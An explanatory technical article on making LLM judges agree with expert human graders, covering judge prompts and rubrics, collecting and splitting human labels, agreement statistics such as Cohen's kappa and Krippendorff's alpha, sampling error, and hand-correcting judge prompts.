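# Aligning LLM judges with human judgements: refining the prompt or fine-tuning the model

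## What an LLM judge is and what can be changed in it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM judge is an LLM that developers instruct or train to grade the outputs of AI systems, such as summaries, chat replies or dietary advice. Grading by people is slow and costly. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE are fast, but they mainly count the words an output shares with a reference text, which works poorly for stories or instructions (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*). Developers now use LLM judges to compare models, filter training data and reward models during training, so an error in a judge's standard can spread into the systems it grades.

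### Input and output

Gu and colleagues write LLM judging as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the output being judged, C is the text around it (mainly the instructions), and ⊕ stands for joining the two. P is the language model, which turns the joined text into probabilities for what comes next. E is the evaluation, which may be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. Getting a different E for the same x requires changing C, changing P, or processing E afterwards.

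Single scoring, which *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls point-wise judgement, gives each output a number on a fixed scale. It takes one call to the model per output. It separates competent answers poorly, because most of them look good on their own. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), the better answer of a pair often scored above 8 out of 10 and the worse one only slightly less. On a five-point scale, a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters gave the better answer a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of cases. GPT-4 had decided which answer was better, so this figure does not measure agreement with people. When scoring was repeated, even the most consistent models returned their most frequent score only 70–80% of the time.

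In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two outputs side by side and must pick the better one. However, models tend to favour an output because of its position in the prompt. The usual remedy, which Li and colleagues trace to 2023, is to run each comparison twice with the order swapped and count contradictory results as a tie. Comparing every pair among ten outputs this way takes 90 calls (45 pairs, each run twice), while scoring each output on its own takes ten. A pairwise winner may also be a bad answer that beat a worse one, so some protocols include a "both bad" option.

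### The judge prompt

The judge prompt is everything in the judge's instructions: the task, the rubric, any examples and the output format. The rubric states the criteria and what each score means. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) takes the term from education, where rubrics guide human markers. The following prompt for grading dietary advice is an invented example.

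| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | You will read a patient's question and an answer written by an AI system. Grade how clear the answer is for this patient. |
| Rubric | 3: a reader without medical training can follow every sentence and knows what to do next. 2: the main advice is clear, but at least one term or step needs explaining. 1: the reader could not act on the answer without help. |
| Example | Question: "Can I eat cheese if I am lactose intolerant?" Answer: "Yes, aged varieties are usually fine." Score: 2, because "aged varieties" needs explaining. |
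| Case to grade | Question: {question} Answer: {answer} |
| Output format | Give one sentence of reasons, then the score as a single digit. |

A program fills in the slots in braces for each case and then extracts the digit from the reply. It can also average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives a probability of 0.7 to the score 2 and 0.3 to the score 3, the weighted score is 2.3, which preserves some of the model's uncertainty. *VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025), a software library for building judges, specifies the scale and output format separately from the prompt that contains the grading logic, so that the form of the reply stays predictable even with small models.

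### Early history

Prompted judges came first. G-Eval (2023) had a model write out evaluation steps for a criterion and then fill in a score. Kalra and Tang report that, with GPT-4, its scores had a correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of summaries. In the same year Lianmin Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 graded the answers. They found that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat, a result that *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) still cites. Trained judges followed within months, partly because outside services raised worries about privacy and reproducibility. JudgeLM and Prometheus were fine-tuned, meaning that further training changed the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Both used training verdicts from GPT-4, so the smaller models learned GPT-4's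 standard rather than that of any group of experts. Gu and colleagues add that such judges often did well on their makers' own tests but generalised poorly beyond them.

### Why a general judge can miss a domain's standard

A judge that agrees with people on general chat may still disagree with specialists. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between pairs of answers to 25 questions in each field, and gave the same pairs to a GPT-4 judge. The judge agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60% and 72%.

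Not every LLM judge has such a gap. When three experts scored 72 research ideas for *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, while the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge fell short only on soundness. Both the task and the model differ from those in the dietetics example, so the stronger model may not fully explain the closer agreement, but a developer should measure the gap before trying to close it.

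When an LLM judge disagrees with experts, the experts may be applying a criterion that nobody wrote down. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, the GPT-4 judge often equated clarity with detail, while the experts wanted short, plain answers. One psychologist said that too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised overall agreement by four points in both fields, but cut agreement with the psychologists on clarity from 70% to 40%. Each of those two percentages comes from only about ten comparisons, so the drop amounts to about three answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites broader evidence that models often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

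Some rating conventions would be hard for any newcomer to guess. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a criterion for whether a chat reply makes good use of a given fact. Some of the dialogues had a placeholder instead of a fact. The human raters tended to pass the replies in these dialogues anyway, while each of three LLM judges failed 12 or 13 of the 18, which was a fair reading of the text they were given.

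Unclear boundaries between scores cause similar problems. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested essays by learners of English, using a grammar scale whose levels differ only in words such as "many", "some" and "few". Both trained raters put one essay at level 2, while all three LLM judges put it at level 1. The raters presumably knew from their training how many errors are normal for such pupils, whereas the judges had only the scale's wording. Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory, and one of their results fits it badly. Given the same wording, Perplexity's Decider, a fine-tuned model that returns probabilities instead of text, matched the essay labels 51.0% of the time, compared with 51.4% for the raters themselves. Sometimes the simplest fix is to remove a boundary. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between LLM judges and people rose by about 20 points when graders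 could no longer award partial credit, although part of that gain comes from having two options instead of three, which leaves less room to disagree.

A judge may also lack facts about the situation. For example, the better answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on who is asking. When *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) supplied follow-up questions and answers about the user, agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 points, and the ranking of two models could flip. But in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), extra information consistently improved safety verdicts on one dataset and had no significant effect on another.

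Finally, a judge can assess individual qualities as the experts do but weigh them differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare pairs of responses overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as specificity or clarity. After they excluded two judges with severe position bias, judges that picked different overall winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home-workout plans, the remaining 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better, but all rated the same plan as more specific. Agreement was lower on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy, where it was 64.2%.

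An LLM judge that weighs qualities differently from experts can rank their work very differently. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to compare literature reviews written by people and by AI systems. The researchers ranked the human-written reviews first among ten sources, while a Qwen judge ranked them eighth. Zhao and colleagues suspect that LLM judges reward fluency and formatting over how well a review organises its field. On overall usefulness, two judge models agreed with each other on 74.7% of verdicts, but the Qwen judge agreed with the researchers on only 60.6%.

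Agreement among judges is therefore a poor guide to the experts' standard. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) located the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them more clearly. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. Correcting a rubric to match the experts' standard requires human labels, which are people's own verdicts on a sample of outputs.

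### What can be changed

The table orders the corrections by what they alter, from the words of the prompt to the whole model.

| What changes | What the correction requires | Can a person read the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric text | Some labelled cases that expose disagreements; no access to weights; very little computing | Yes |
| Examples in the prompt | A few labelled cases, or a larger pool to choose from; no access to weights; a longer prompt on every call | Yes |
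| Weights on attribute verdicts | Tens to hundreds of labels; no access to the model's weights; separate calls for each attribute | Yes, as a list of attributes and numbers |
| Soft prompt | Labels; access to the model's internals; a training run | No |
| LoRA | Often hundreds of labels or more; access to weights or a vendor's training service; a single processor can suffice | No |
| All weights | Usually more labels still; the same access; far more computing | No |

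Editing the rubric or examples changes only the text C. Huynh and colleagues found that representative examples and added context tended to bring judges closer to human graders, while complicated rubrics tended to move them further away. Zhao and colleagues added expert verdicts on similar reviews and research gaps identified by experts to the prompt. On overall usefulness, the correlation between the judge's and the experts' rankings of systems rose from 0.467 to 0.792. They used one set of 500 comparisons for both calibration and testing, which may inflate the result.

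Reweighting keeps the judge's verdicts on single attributes and learns from labels how much each should count. Cao and colleagues use the formula P(A wins) = σ(b + w·d), where d lists which answer has more of each attribute, w holds one weight per attribute, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If answer A is shorter (+1) and answer B is more detailed (−1), with weights of 1.2 for brevity and 0.5 for detail and b at zero, the sum is 0.7 and A wins with a probability of about 0.67. Swapping the two weights lowers the probability to 0.33, although the judge's verdicts have not changed. Judging all 87 attributes with the answers in both orders takes 174 calls per pair.

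The weights control a judge more directly than a rubric does. A rubric can name brevity and detail, but the outcome when they conflict still depends on the model, so someone can read the whole rubric and still misjudge its effect. When Cao and colleagues put the most important attributes into the prompt of a small Qwen judge, its accuracy rose, but its fitted weights moved further from the target.

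The remaining corrections change numbers that no one can read as instructions. A language model first converts each word or fragment of a word into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A soft prompt is a short series of extra vectors placed before the input. Training adjusts these vectors, which need not correspond to any words, while the model's weights stay fixed. For a soft prompt of 20 vectors with 4,096 numbers each, training adjusts 81,920 numbers.

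LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves an original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at a width of eight have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of every matrix and takes much more computing. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) lists sixteen Nvidia B200 processors for full fine-tuning and a single processor for LoRA. Both methods raise the probability of the verdicts that people gave, but only tests on new cases can show what else the training changed.

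Corrections further down the table can alter more of the judge's behaviour, including habits that no instruction would change. With only a small set of labels, they can also go wrong in more ways, and expert labels are scarce in most fields. The practical question is which correction brings the judge closest to the experts for a given domain and number of human labels.

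## Collecting human judgements and measuring agreement

Prompt refinement and fine-tuning both start from human labels, so mistakes in collecting those labels carry over to either method. A developer has to decide who the labelers are, what to ask them, which outputs to show them, and which labels to set aside for the final test.

### Who labels

In hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations recommends finding the one person whose judgement matters most for the product. For a mental-health assistant, that may be a psychologist. Relying on one expert gives the LLM judge a single standard to match. The consultant also warns developers against acting as the expert themselves.

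With a single labeller, however, nobody can tell how much another expert would have disagreed. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask for at least three people to label 50 to 100 outputs before a judge replaces human graders. A developer can combine the two approaches by having one expert label the cases for refining the prompt and at least two more join for the final test.

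Labellers often need preparation too. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluates language models in Russian, candidate labellers had to score at least 0.7 on an exam that compared their answers with reference answers. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, started with a pilot in which ten professional annotators labelled about 50 items per dataset. They answered the annotators' questions and revised the guidelines before collecting five independent labels for each of 1,500 items in each dataset. The labels for all seven datasets cost $4,078, or less than ten cents each. Specialists such as dietitians would cost far more.

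### What to ask for

The consultant prefers a pass/fail verdict to a score from 1 to 5, because graders rarely agree on what separates a 3 from a 4. The expert also has to decide what matters most in order to give a verdict. But a marginal pass and an excellent answer get the same label, so a judge that has to rank good answers needs scores or preferences.

In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had 15 practitioners build judges that grade single outputs and judges that compare pairs. They preferred grading when they wanted clarity and control over each item, and comparison when the criterion was subjective or nuanced. Comparing every pair soon takes a lot of time for people and a lot of compute for models.

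Whatever the format, a written reason adds information that the label lacks. The consultant's example comes from Honeycomb, a company whose software turns plain-language requests into database queries. A user asked for the slowest trace (a trace records the path of one request through a system), and the company's expert, Phillip Carter, marked the resulting query as bad. From that label alone, a prompt writer might blame the sorting, the limit of one result or the use of a maximum. Carter's critique explained that the query would show the longest duration over time instead of the slowest trace, because it did not group its results by trace. The prompt writer can turn that explanation into a rule.

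Another of Carter's critiques concerned a request for counts "per hour". The query covered one hour, and he wanted at least ten hours so that the user could see a pattern. Nobody could have worked out that figure from the request or from the word "bad".

Reasons are useful for passes as well. In one of the consultant's examples, an assistant cancels a flight without asking the user to confirm. The output passes because the user got what they wanted, but the critique notes the missing confirmation. Without the critique, a reader couldn't tell whether the expert had noticed it. The consultant suggests writing critiques that a new employee could understand. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) gave an LLM a set of critiques, each tied to a rating level, and had it summarise them into a revised rubric. People do not always know why they reached a verdict, though, so a rule drawn from one critique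 needs checking against other labels.

The expert and the judge should also see the same information, such as a customer's account history.

### Which outputs to label, and how to divide them

The consultant lists the product's features, the situations that may arise and the kinds of people who use it, then looks for cases that cover the combinations. For an order-tracking assistant, the situations might include a customer with three open orders and one whose order number does not exist. Real requests are best, but an LLM can write requests to fill gaps, as long as the system under test produces the answers. The consultant begins with about 30 examples and adds more until they stop revealing new kinds of failure.

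After about two rounds, the consultant mostly searches for cases that resemble known errors, while still drawing some at random. This finds material for the rubric quickly, and a program can help choose the cases. But it also overrepresents failures. If 20% of real outputs fail but 50% of sampled outputs do, agreement on that sample does not show how often the judge would agree with humans in everyday use. The final test therefore needs a random sample of real outputs.

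The developer should split the labelled cases into three sets. They can read the refining set freely, copy examples from it into the prompt, or train a model on it. They then use the choosing set to compare the resulting prompts or models, and leave the held-out set unused until the final test.

A separate choosing set is needed because a prompt writer edits the prompt until it handles the refining cases, so success on those cases is little evidence that it will handle new ones. Once the choosing set has been used to pick the best prompt, that prompt's score on it tends to be too high as well. Suppose ten prompts would each agree with the experts 85% of the time in the long run. On 100 cases, some would score higher by luck, and if their errors were independent, the best would score about 90% on average. Similar prompts make many of the same errors, so the inflation is usually smaller than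 this, but some remains.

Ke and colleagues used 200 items per task for refining and 1,000 for testing. They picked the best version of their system by its score on those 200 items, which may have favoured a version that overfitted them but did not bias the test. Few teams have 1,000 expert labels. With 200, a developer might use 60 for refining, 40 for choosing and 100 for the final test. Several answers to the same question belong in the same set, since otherwise near-copies of test items could end up in the refining or choosing sets. A fixed test set is also useful later. *Who Drifted* (2026) keeps a set of items with frozen human labels out of all calibration, so that any change in the scores on it must come from the judge.

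### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but also work out their criteria by grading. They called the resulting changes criteria drift. The process described above, however, assumes that experts know their standard before they start.

The EvalGen tool uses an LLM to suggest criteria and to write several candidate checks for each one, either as code or as a judge prompt. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those marks. Nine practitioners tried it on a task in which GPT-3.5 extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets.

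Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any answer that contained an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing more answers, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns, so their earlier labels no longer matched their standard. One of them also admitted to giving two bad grades only to stay consistent with previous ones.

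Participants could also use the same words for different criteria. All nine wanted no hashtags in the output. For one, this meant that a tweet with "#Nike" should not yield Nike as an entity at all. Another wanted Nike in the list, but without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the hashtag character and so matched only the second person's grades.

This was a small study of developers who had at most 40 minutes with the tool, and most kept the task they were given. They may just have been learning the task, in which case their criteria would have settled with time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and any change to the underlying system produces new outputs. The study was too short to test whether the criteria would keep changing.

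Ashktorab and colleagues also saw some of the practitioners they observed change both their criteria and their verdicts. Carter said that reading the judge's critiques made him realise he had been inconsistent on some edge cases. However, not every change is an improvement. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds confused correctness with depth and merged criteria by intuition. They became more familiar with the criteria without necessarily grading more accurately.

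A label is therefore a record of what one person decided under the criteria they held at the time. When the judge contradicts it, the label may be the one that needs correcting. This has several practical consequences:

- Experts should grade a first batch before anyone writes the rubric. One EvalGen participant, who had started with the criteria, said afterwards that everyone should have to look at 20 outputs first. The developers of Attune, a scoring tool that *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes, also derive criteria from outputs, by comparing what outputs with the same score share and what sets them apart from the rest.
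- When a criterion changes, someone has to regrade the earlier outputs. Storing the rubric version with each label shows which ones are out of date.
- For the final test, the rubric should stay fixed and the experts should not see the judge's verdicts. An expert who revises labels after reading the judge's arguments may move towards the judge, and agreement would then rise without any improvement in the judge.
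- Showing each expert a few outputs twice, some days apart, reveals how consistent they are with themselves.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the judge and the human give the same label. If an expert and a judge grade the same 200 outputs and give the same label on 170, raw agreement is 85%.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
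| Human passes | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Human fails | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The judge and the human agree on 150 + 20 = 170 of the 200 outputs, or 85%. That is only 5 percentage points above the 80% that a judge would reach by passing every output, because the human passed 160 of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance using the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The human passes 80% of outputs, the judge passes 85%, and they agree on 85%. If they assigned labels at these rates regardless of content, both would pass an output 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the time and both would fail it 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 71%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance,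 which is the score of the judge that passes everything.

Neither number shows that the judge misses 20 of the 40 failures, which is the most important problem. The consultant at hamel.dev recommends reporting precision and recall when one label is much more common than the other. For failures, recall is the share of outputs failed by the human that the judge also fails (20 of 40, or 50%). Precision is the share of outputs failed by the judge that the human also fails (20 of 30, or 67%).

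Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If a judge with the same error rates, recognising 94% of good outputs and 50% of bad ones, is given a sample in which only 5% of outputs are bad, raw agreement rises to 92% while kappa falls to 0.33. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figures. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out because one label dominated its validation sets, and uses two alternatives. PABAK sets chance agreement for two labels at 50%, and Gwet's AC1 lowers the chance estimate as one label becomes more dominant. The judge in the example scores higher on both, even though it still misses half of the failures.

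| Measure, for the same 200 outputs | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.48 |
| PABAK | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.79 |
| Recall on failures | 50% |
| Precision on failures | 67% |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. With two raters and two labels, it is close to Cohen's kappa. Alpha works for any number of raters, allows missing labels and can treat a gap of three points as worse than a gap of one. Cohen's kappa works for only two raters, but its weighted version also accounts for the size of the gap. With quadratic weights, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

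For numerical scores, the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the judge's score and the human's. Rank correlation measures how closely the two agree on the order of the outputs. Spearman's version correlates the ranks, while Kendall's is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If a human gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the rank correlation is 1, the maximum, even though the MAE is also 1. A judge can also have a low MAE but be unable to rank outputs. If humans give 90 outputs a 4 and ten outputs a 2, a judge that always answers 4 has an MAE of only 0.2.

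Human graders also agree more closely on which answers are better than on what score each deserves. For *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams, three legal experts independently scored 50 answers. Their scores had an average Pearson correlation of 0.70, but a weighted kappa of only 0.49. This happens when some graders are stricter than others or use more of the scale. Correlation may be enough for a judge that only has to rank systems, but the level of the scores also matters if, for example, an answer must score at least 4 before a patient sees it.

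An overall agreement figure can also hide large differences between criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges graded replies to users with signs of psychosis. Their kappas against the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall, but from 0.34 to 1.00 on single criteria. The verbal grades that often accompany kappa can't replace these figures, because papers apply them inconsistently. This paper calls 0.56 "moderate", for example, while *LEXam* calls 0.49 "substantial".

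### Sampling error

These figures all come from samples, so each has a margin of error. For raw agreement p on n randomly chosen outputs, the 95% margin is roughly ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 85% agreement, that is about 7 percentage points with 100 labelled outputs and 3.5 with 400.

| Labels | Margin | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13 points | 72% to 98% |
| 100 | ±7 points | 78% to 92% |
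| 400 | ±3.5 points | 81.5% to 88.5% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. A developer can learn a lot about the judge's mistakes from thirty examples, but cannot tell from them whether the judge is mediocre or excellent.

The margin is wider for rare events. In the example with 200 outputs, recall on failures is estimated from only 40 cases, so the 50% figure has a margin of about 15 points. Reducing that to 7 points would take about 200 failures, or about 1,000 labelled outputs at the same failure rate. An extra random sample of outputs that the judge has passed can show, with less labelling, whether it misses many failures.

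Kappa is also uncertain, with a margin of about 0.17 in the example. The usual way to find such margins is the bootstrap. A program draws 200 cases with replacement from the original 200, recalculates kappa, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. None of these margins accounts for mistakes in the labels or a sample that does not resemble real use.

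### Agreement among humans as the yardstick

Agreement of 70% may be poor for one task and excellent for another. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, point out that individual people also disagree with the majority label, so the highest score a judge can be expected to reach against that label is unknown. In their 20 datasets, Krippendorff's alpha among humans ranged from 0.01 for preferences between synthetic voices to 0.90 for a text task on loneliness.

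The natural comparison for a judge's agreement with humans is therefore the humans' agreement with each other on the same outputs. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report that their judge agreed with humans 62–80% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 69–77%. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports each judge's kappa, with its bootstrap range, alongside the ten kappas between pairs of its five annotators.

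The same applies to errors in scores. In data that Calderon and colleagues collected, three experts who rated summaries from 1 to 5 differed by 0.51 points on average, while people who rated the quality of prompts on the same scale differed by 0.84. A judge with an MAE of 0.7 would differ from the humans more than they differ from each other when rating summaries, but less when rating prompts.

Agreement between the judge and humans must be measured against the same kind of reference as agreement among humans. If four raters each give the right pass/fail verdict 85% of the time and make independent errors, any two of them agree about 75% of the time. Each agrees with the majority of the other three about 81% of the time, because a majority makes fewer errors than an individual. If one of the four is an LLM judge, comparing its 81% with the humans' 75% makes it look better than they are, although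 all four are equally accurate. Using the majority as the reference can also lower a judge's score. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, mentions a judge that matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but the majority of experts in only 51%.

Calderon and colleagues designed a test to compare an LLM judge fairly with human annotators. It leaves out one human at a time and checks, for each output, whether the judge or that human is closer to the remaining humans. The judge can do slightly worse than the human because its labels are cheaper, and the recommended allowance is largest when the humans are experts. The judge passes if, with this allowance, it does well enough against at least half of the humans. In a task about relationships between words, GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time but passed because the crowd-workers agreed with each other only 33% of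 the time. On MT-Bench, it matched the majority 68% of the time but failed because it did not do well enough against any of the three experts.

This test works best when the same people label every output, which is often impractical. Omar and colleagues replace one of three human labels on each output with the judge's label and check whether alpha drops by more than a small margin. About 100 outputs with three labels each were often enough. When they gave each judge its best prompting method, 95 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed. On one dataset with known correct answers, eight of the nine setups at least as accurate as a typical human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

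Passing the test means little when the humans barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random started to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. In that case, a developer should first find out why the humans disagree.

### When experts disagree

Annotators sometimes disagree because the guidelines are unclear. A pilot such as the one Ke and colleagues ran reveals these cases, and clarifying the rule and relabelling resolves them. Annotators may also be careless or poorly trained, which exams and extra labels can reduce. But some disagreement remains. Even with detailed guidelines and a pilot, agreement among Ke and colleagues' annotators ranged from 0.39 to 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but handles more than two raters.

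If the remaining differences are matters of judgement, the team has to decide whose standard the judge should apply. It can follow one responsible expert, as the consultant at hamel.dev advises, or let the experts discuss the disputed cases and revise their verdicts. It can also keep all the verdicts and report their distribution. *MEQA* (2025), a framework for assessing benchmarks, gives high marks to benchmarks that use either discussion or the full distribution. Discussion can produce a clearer rubric, but one confident expert may sway the others, so the original independent labels are worth keeping too.

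A majority vote is convenient, but it makes a 3–2 split look the same as a unanimous verdict. Ke and colleagues scored more leniently, counting a model's answer as correct if at least two of the five annotators had given it. Under this rule, when there are only two possible labels and the annotators split 3–2, both answers count as correct.

Using the majority label can also hide disagreement from a minority with good reasons. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that followed the larger of two groups usually passed their test, even though it ignored the smaller group's standard. If dietitians who treat children disagree systematically with those who treat adults, the developer should test the judge against each group separately, which requires at least three labels per output from each group.

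Disputed outputs should stay in the held-out set, because removing them leaves only the easy cases and makes the judge look better than it is. It is more useful to report agreement separately for unanimous and split cases. If the judge passes an output that all the experts failed, it is clearly wrong, but an error on a 3–2 split may only mean that it agreed with the minority.

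## Correcting the judge's prompt by hand

A developer with human labels can compare them with the judge's verdicts case by case and rewrite the parts of the prompt that cause the differences. The developer gets ideas for edits from the refining set, then uses the choosing set to check whether those edits also help on other cases.

### The loop

The consultant at hamel.dev recommends fixing obvious faults in the graded system before building a judge, since the judge's purpose is to find faults that nobody has noticed yet. The judge prompt for Honeycomb combined a description of the query language, some guidelines and several example queries, each with the expert's critique and verdict. From a starting prompt like this, the work proceeds in rounds:

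1. Run the judge on every case in the refining set. Save each verdict with its reason, the prompt version and the model version.
2. Check that the program has extracted the verdicts correctly.
3. Read every disagreement, with the judge's reason next to the expert's critique, and write down the most likely cause.
4. Change one thing in the prompt, starting with the cause of the most frequent or most serious disagreements.
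5. Run the new prompt on all the cases, including those the judge already graded correctly.
6. Keep the edit if it repairs clearly more cases than it breaks. Otherwise, restore the old version.

Checking that a judge's verdicts were extracted correctly can save a lot of pointless edits to its prompt. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a judge's first run on a small model's trivia answers seemed to produce 190 verdicts of "correct", ten of "retracted" and none of "incorrect". The researchers had already seen wrong answers in the transcripts, so these counts could not be right. Their program searched each reply for the word CORRECT and therefore counted INCORRECT as a match, which no change to the prompt would have fixed.

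Making one edit at a time shows the effect of each edit. If a developer makes two edits at once, and one fixes ten cases while the other breaks eight, the judge gets two more cases right overall and the harmful edit stays in the prompt. The judge's stated reason for a score is only a clue, because a model can give a plausible explanation that had little influence on the score. If an edit addresses the stated reason and the verdict stays the same, something else probably caused it.

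Disagreements among LLM judges are a poor substitute for disagreements with people as a guide to correcting the prompt. Han and Kim tried rewriting the judge's prompt without human labels on news summaries, a medical dataset and a dialogue dataset. On the medical and dialogue datasets, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with people rose by the amount they had set in advance.

### Causes of disagreement and the matching edits

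Only some disagreements between the judge and human annotators call for a new prompt. Luo and Gao (2026) describe in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* how Meta evaluates chat agents that answer customers for businesses. Their team sorts disagreements by whether they require a corrected label, a clearer guideline or a better judge. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) adds a category for outputs that break the required format, such as a score outside the permitted range. Sorting disagreements more finely helps in choosing how to edit the prompt.

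| Cause | What the disagreement looks like | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing criterion | The expert's critique names a quality that the rubric does not mention | Add the criterion as a general rule |
| Vague boundary between scores | The judge and the expert describe the same flaw but give neighbouring scores | State what separates the two scores and add an example of each |
| Reversed scale | The judge's reason is full of praise, but the score is the worst one | Write out what each end of the scale means, or replace digits with words |
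| Missing context | The expert relied on a fact that the judge did not have | Add the fact to the judge's input |
| Wrong priority between criteria | Both list the same strengths and flaws, but a different one decides the verdict | State which criterion wins in a conflict |
| Human labelling error | On a second look, the expert changes the verdict | Correct the label and leave the prompt alone |

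Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tuned a prompt by hand for a judge that checks whether a sentence correctly expresses a given set of facts. Some of the facts were deliberately false, so the final prompt includes the criterion that even an absurd claim, such as a period "from 2000 to 1900", deserves full marks if it matches the facts supplied.

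The same prompt also clarifies when a sentence counts as being in the wrong language, which earns the lowest score. An English sentence may consist mostly of long Czech names, so the judge must identify the language only from the words around those names. Seven of the prompt's eight worked examples deserve the top score, which suggests that the researchers were mainly correcting a judge that found faults where there were none.

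A reversed scale often comes from the wording of the question. Some of Meta's judges answer "yes" when a reply contains no hallucination, while a metric for hallucinations counts the replies that do contain one. Luo and Gao therefore convert all verdicts to the same direction before computing agreement. Without this step, kappa can fall below zero even though the judge detects the flaw reliably.

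If the judge lacks context, rewriting the rubric will not help. For example, a judge needs to know a shop's policy to tell whether its assistant was right to promise delivery in three days. At Meta, all judges get such facts from one shared, versioned source, so two judges cannot grade the same conversation using different information.

More context can also make a judge worse. Kochelka and colleagues added one line to the prompt to tell the judge whether the supplied facts were true, false or fictional. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weighted kappa with the human labels fell from 0.592 to 0.499, while rerunning the old prompt gave 0.568. Their other main judge, Kimi K3, hardly changed.

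The wrong priority can produce many false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges that look for failures in MagicSchool's AI products for schools. Their rubrics contained long checklists, and any single item could trigger a fail. The team used three standard edits, which told a judge to pass the answer if the violation is a matter of opinion, to fail it only if the flaw dominates the answer, or to judge the answer as a whole instead of item by item. They chose the last edit most often, for 11 of the 21 judges.

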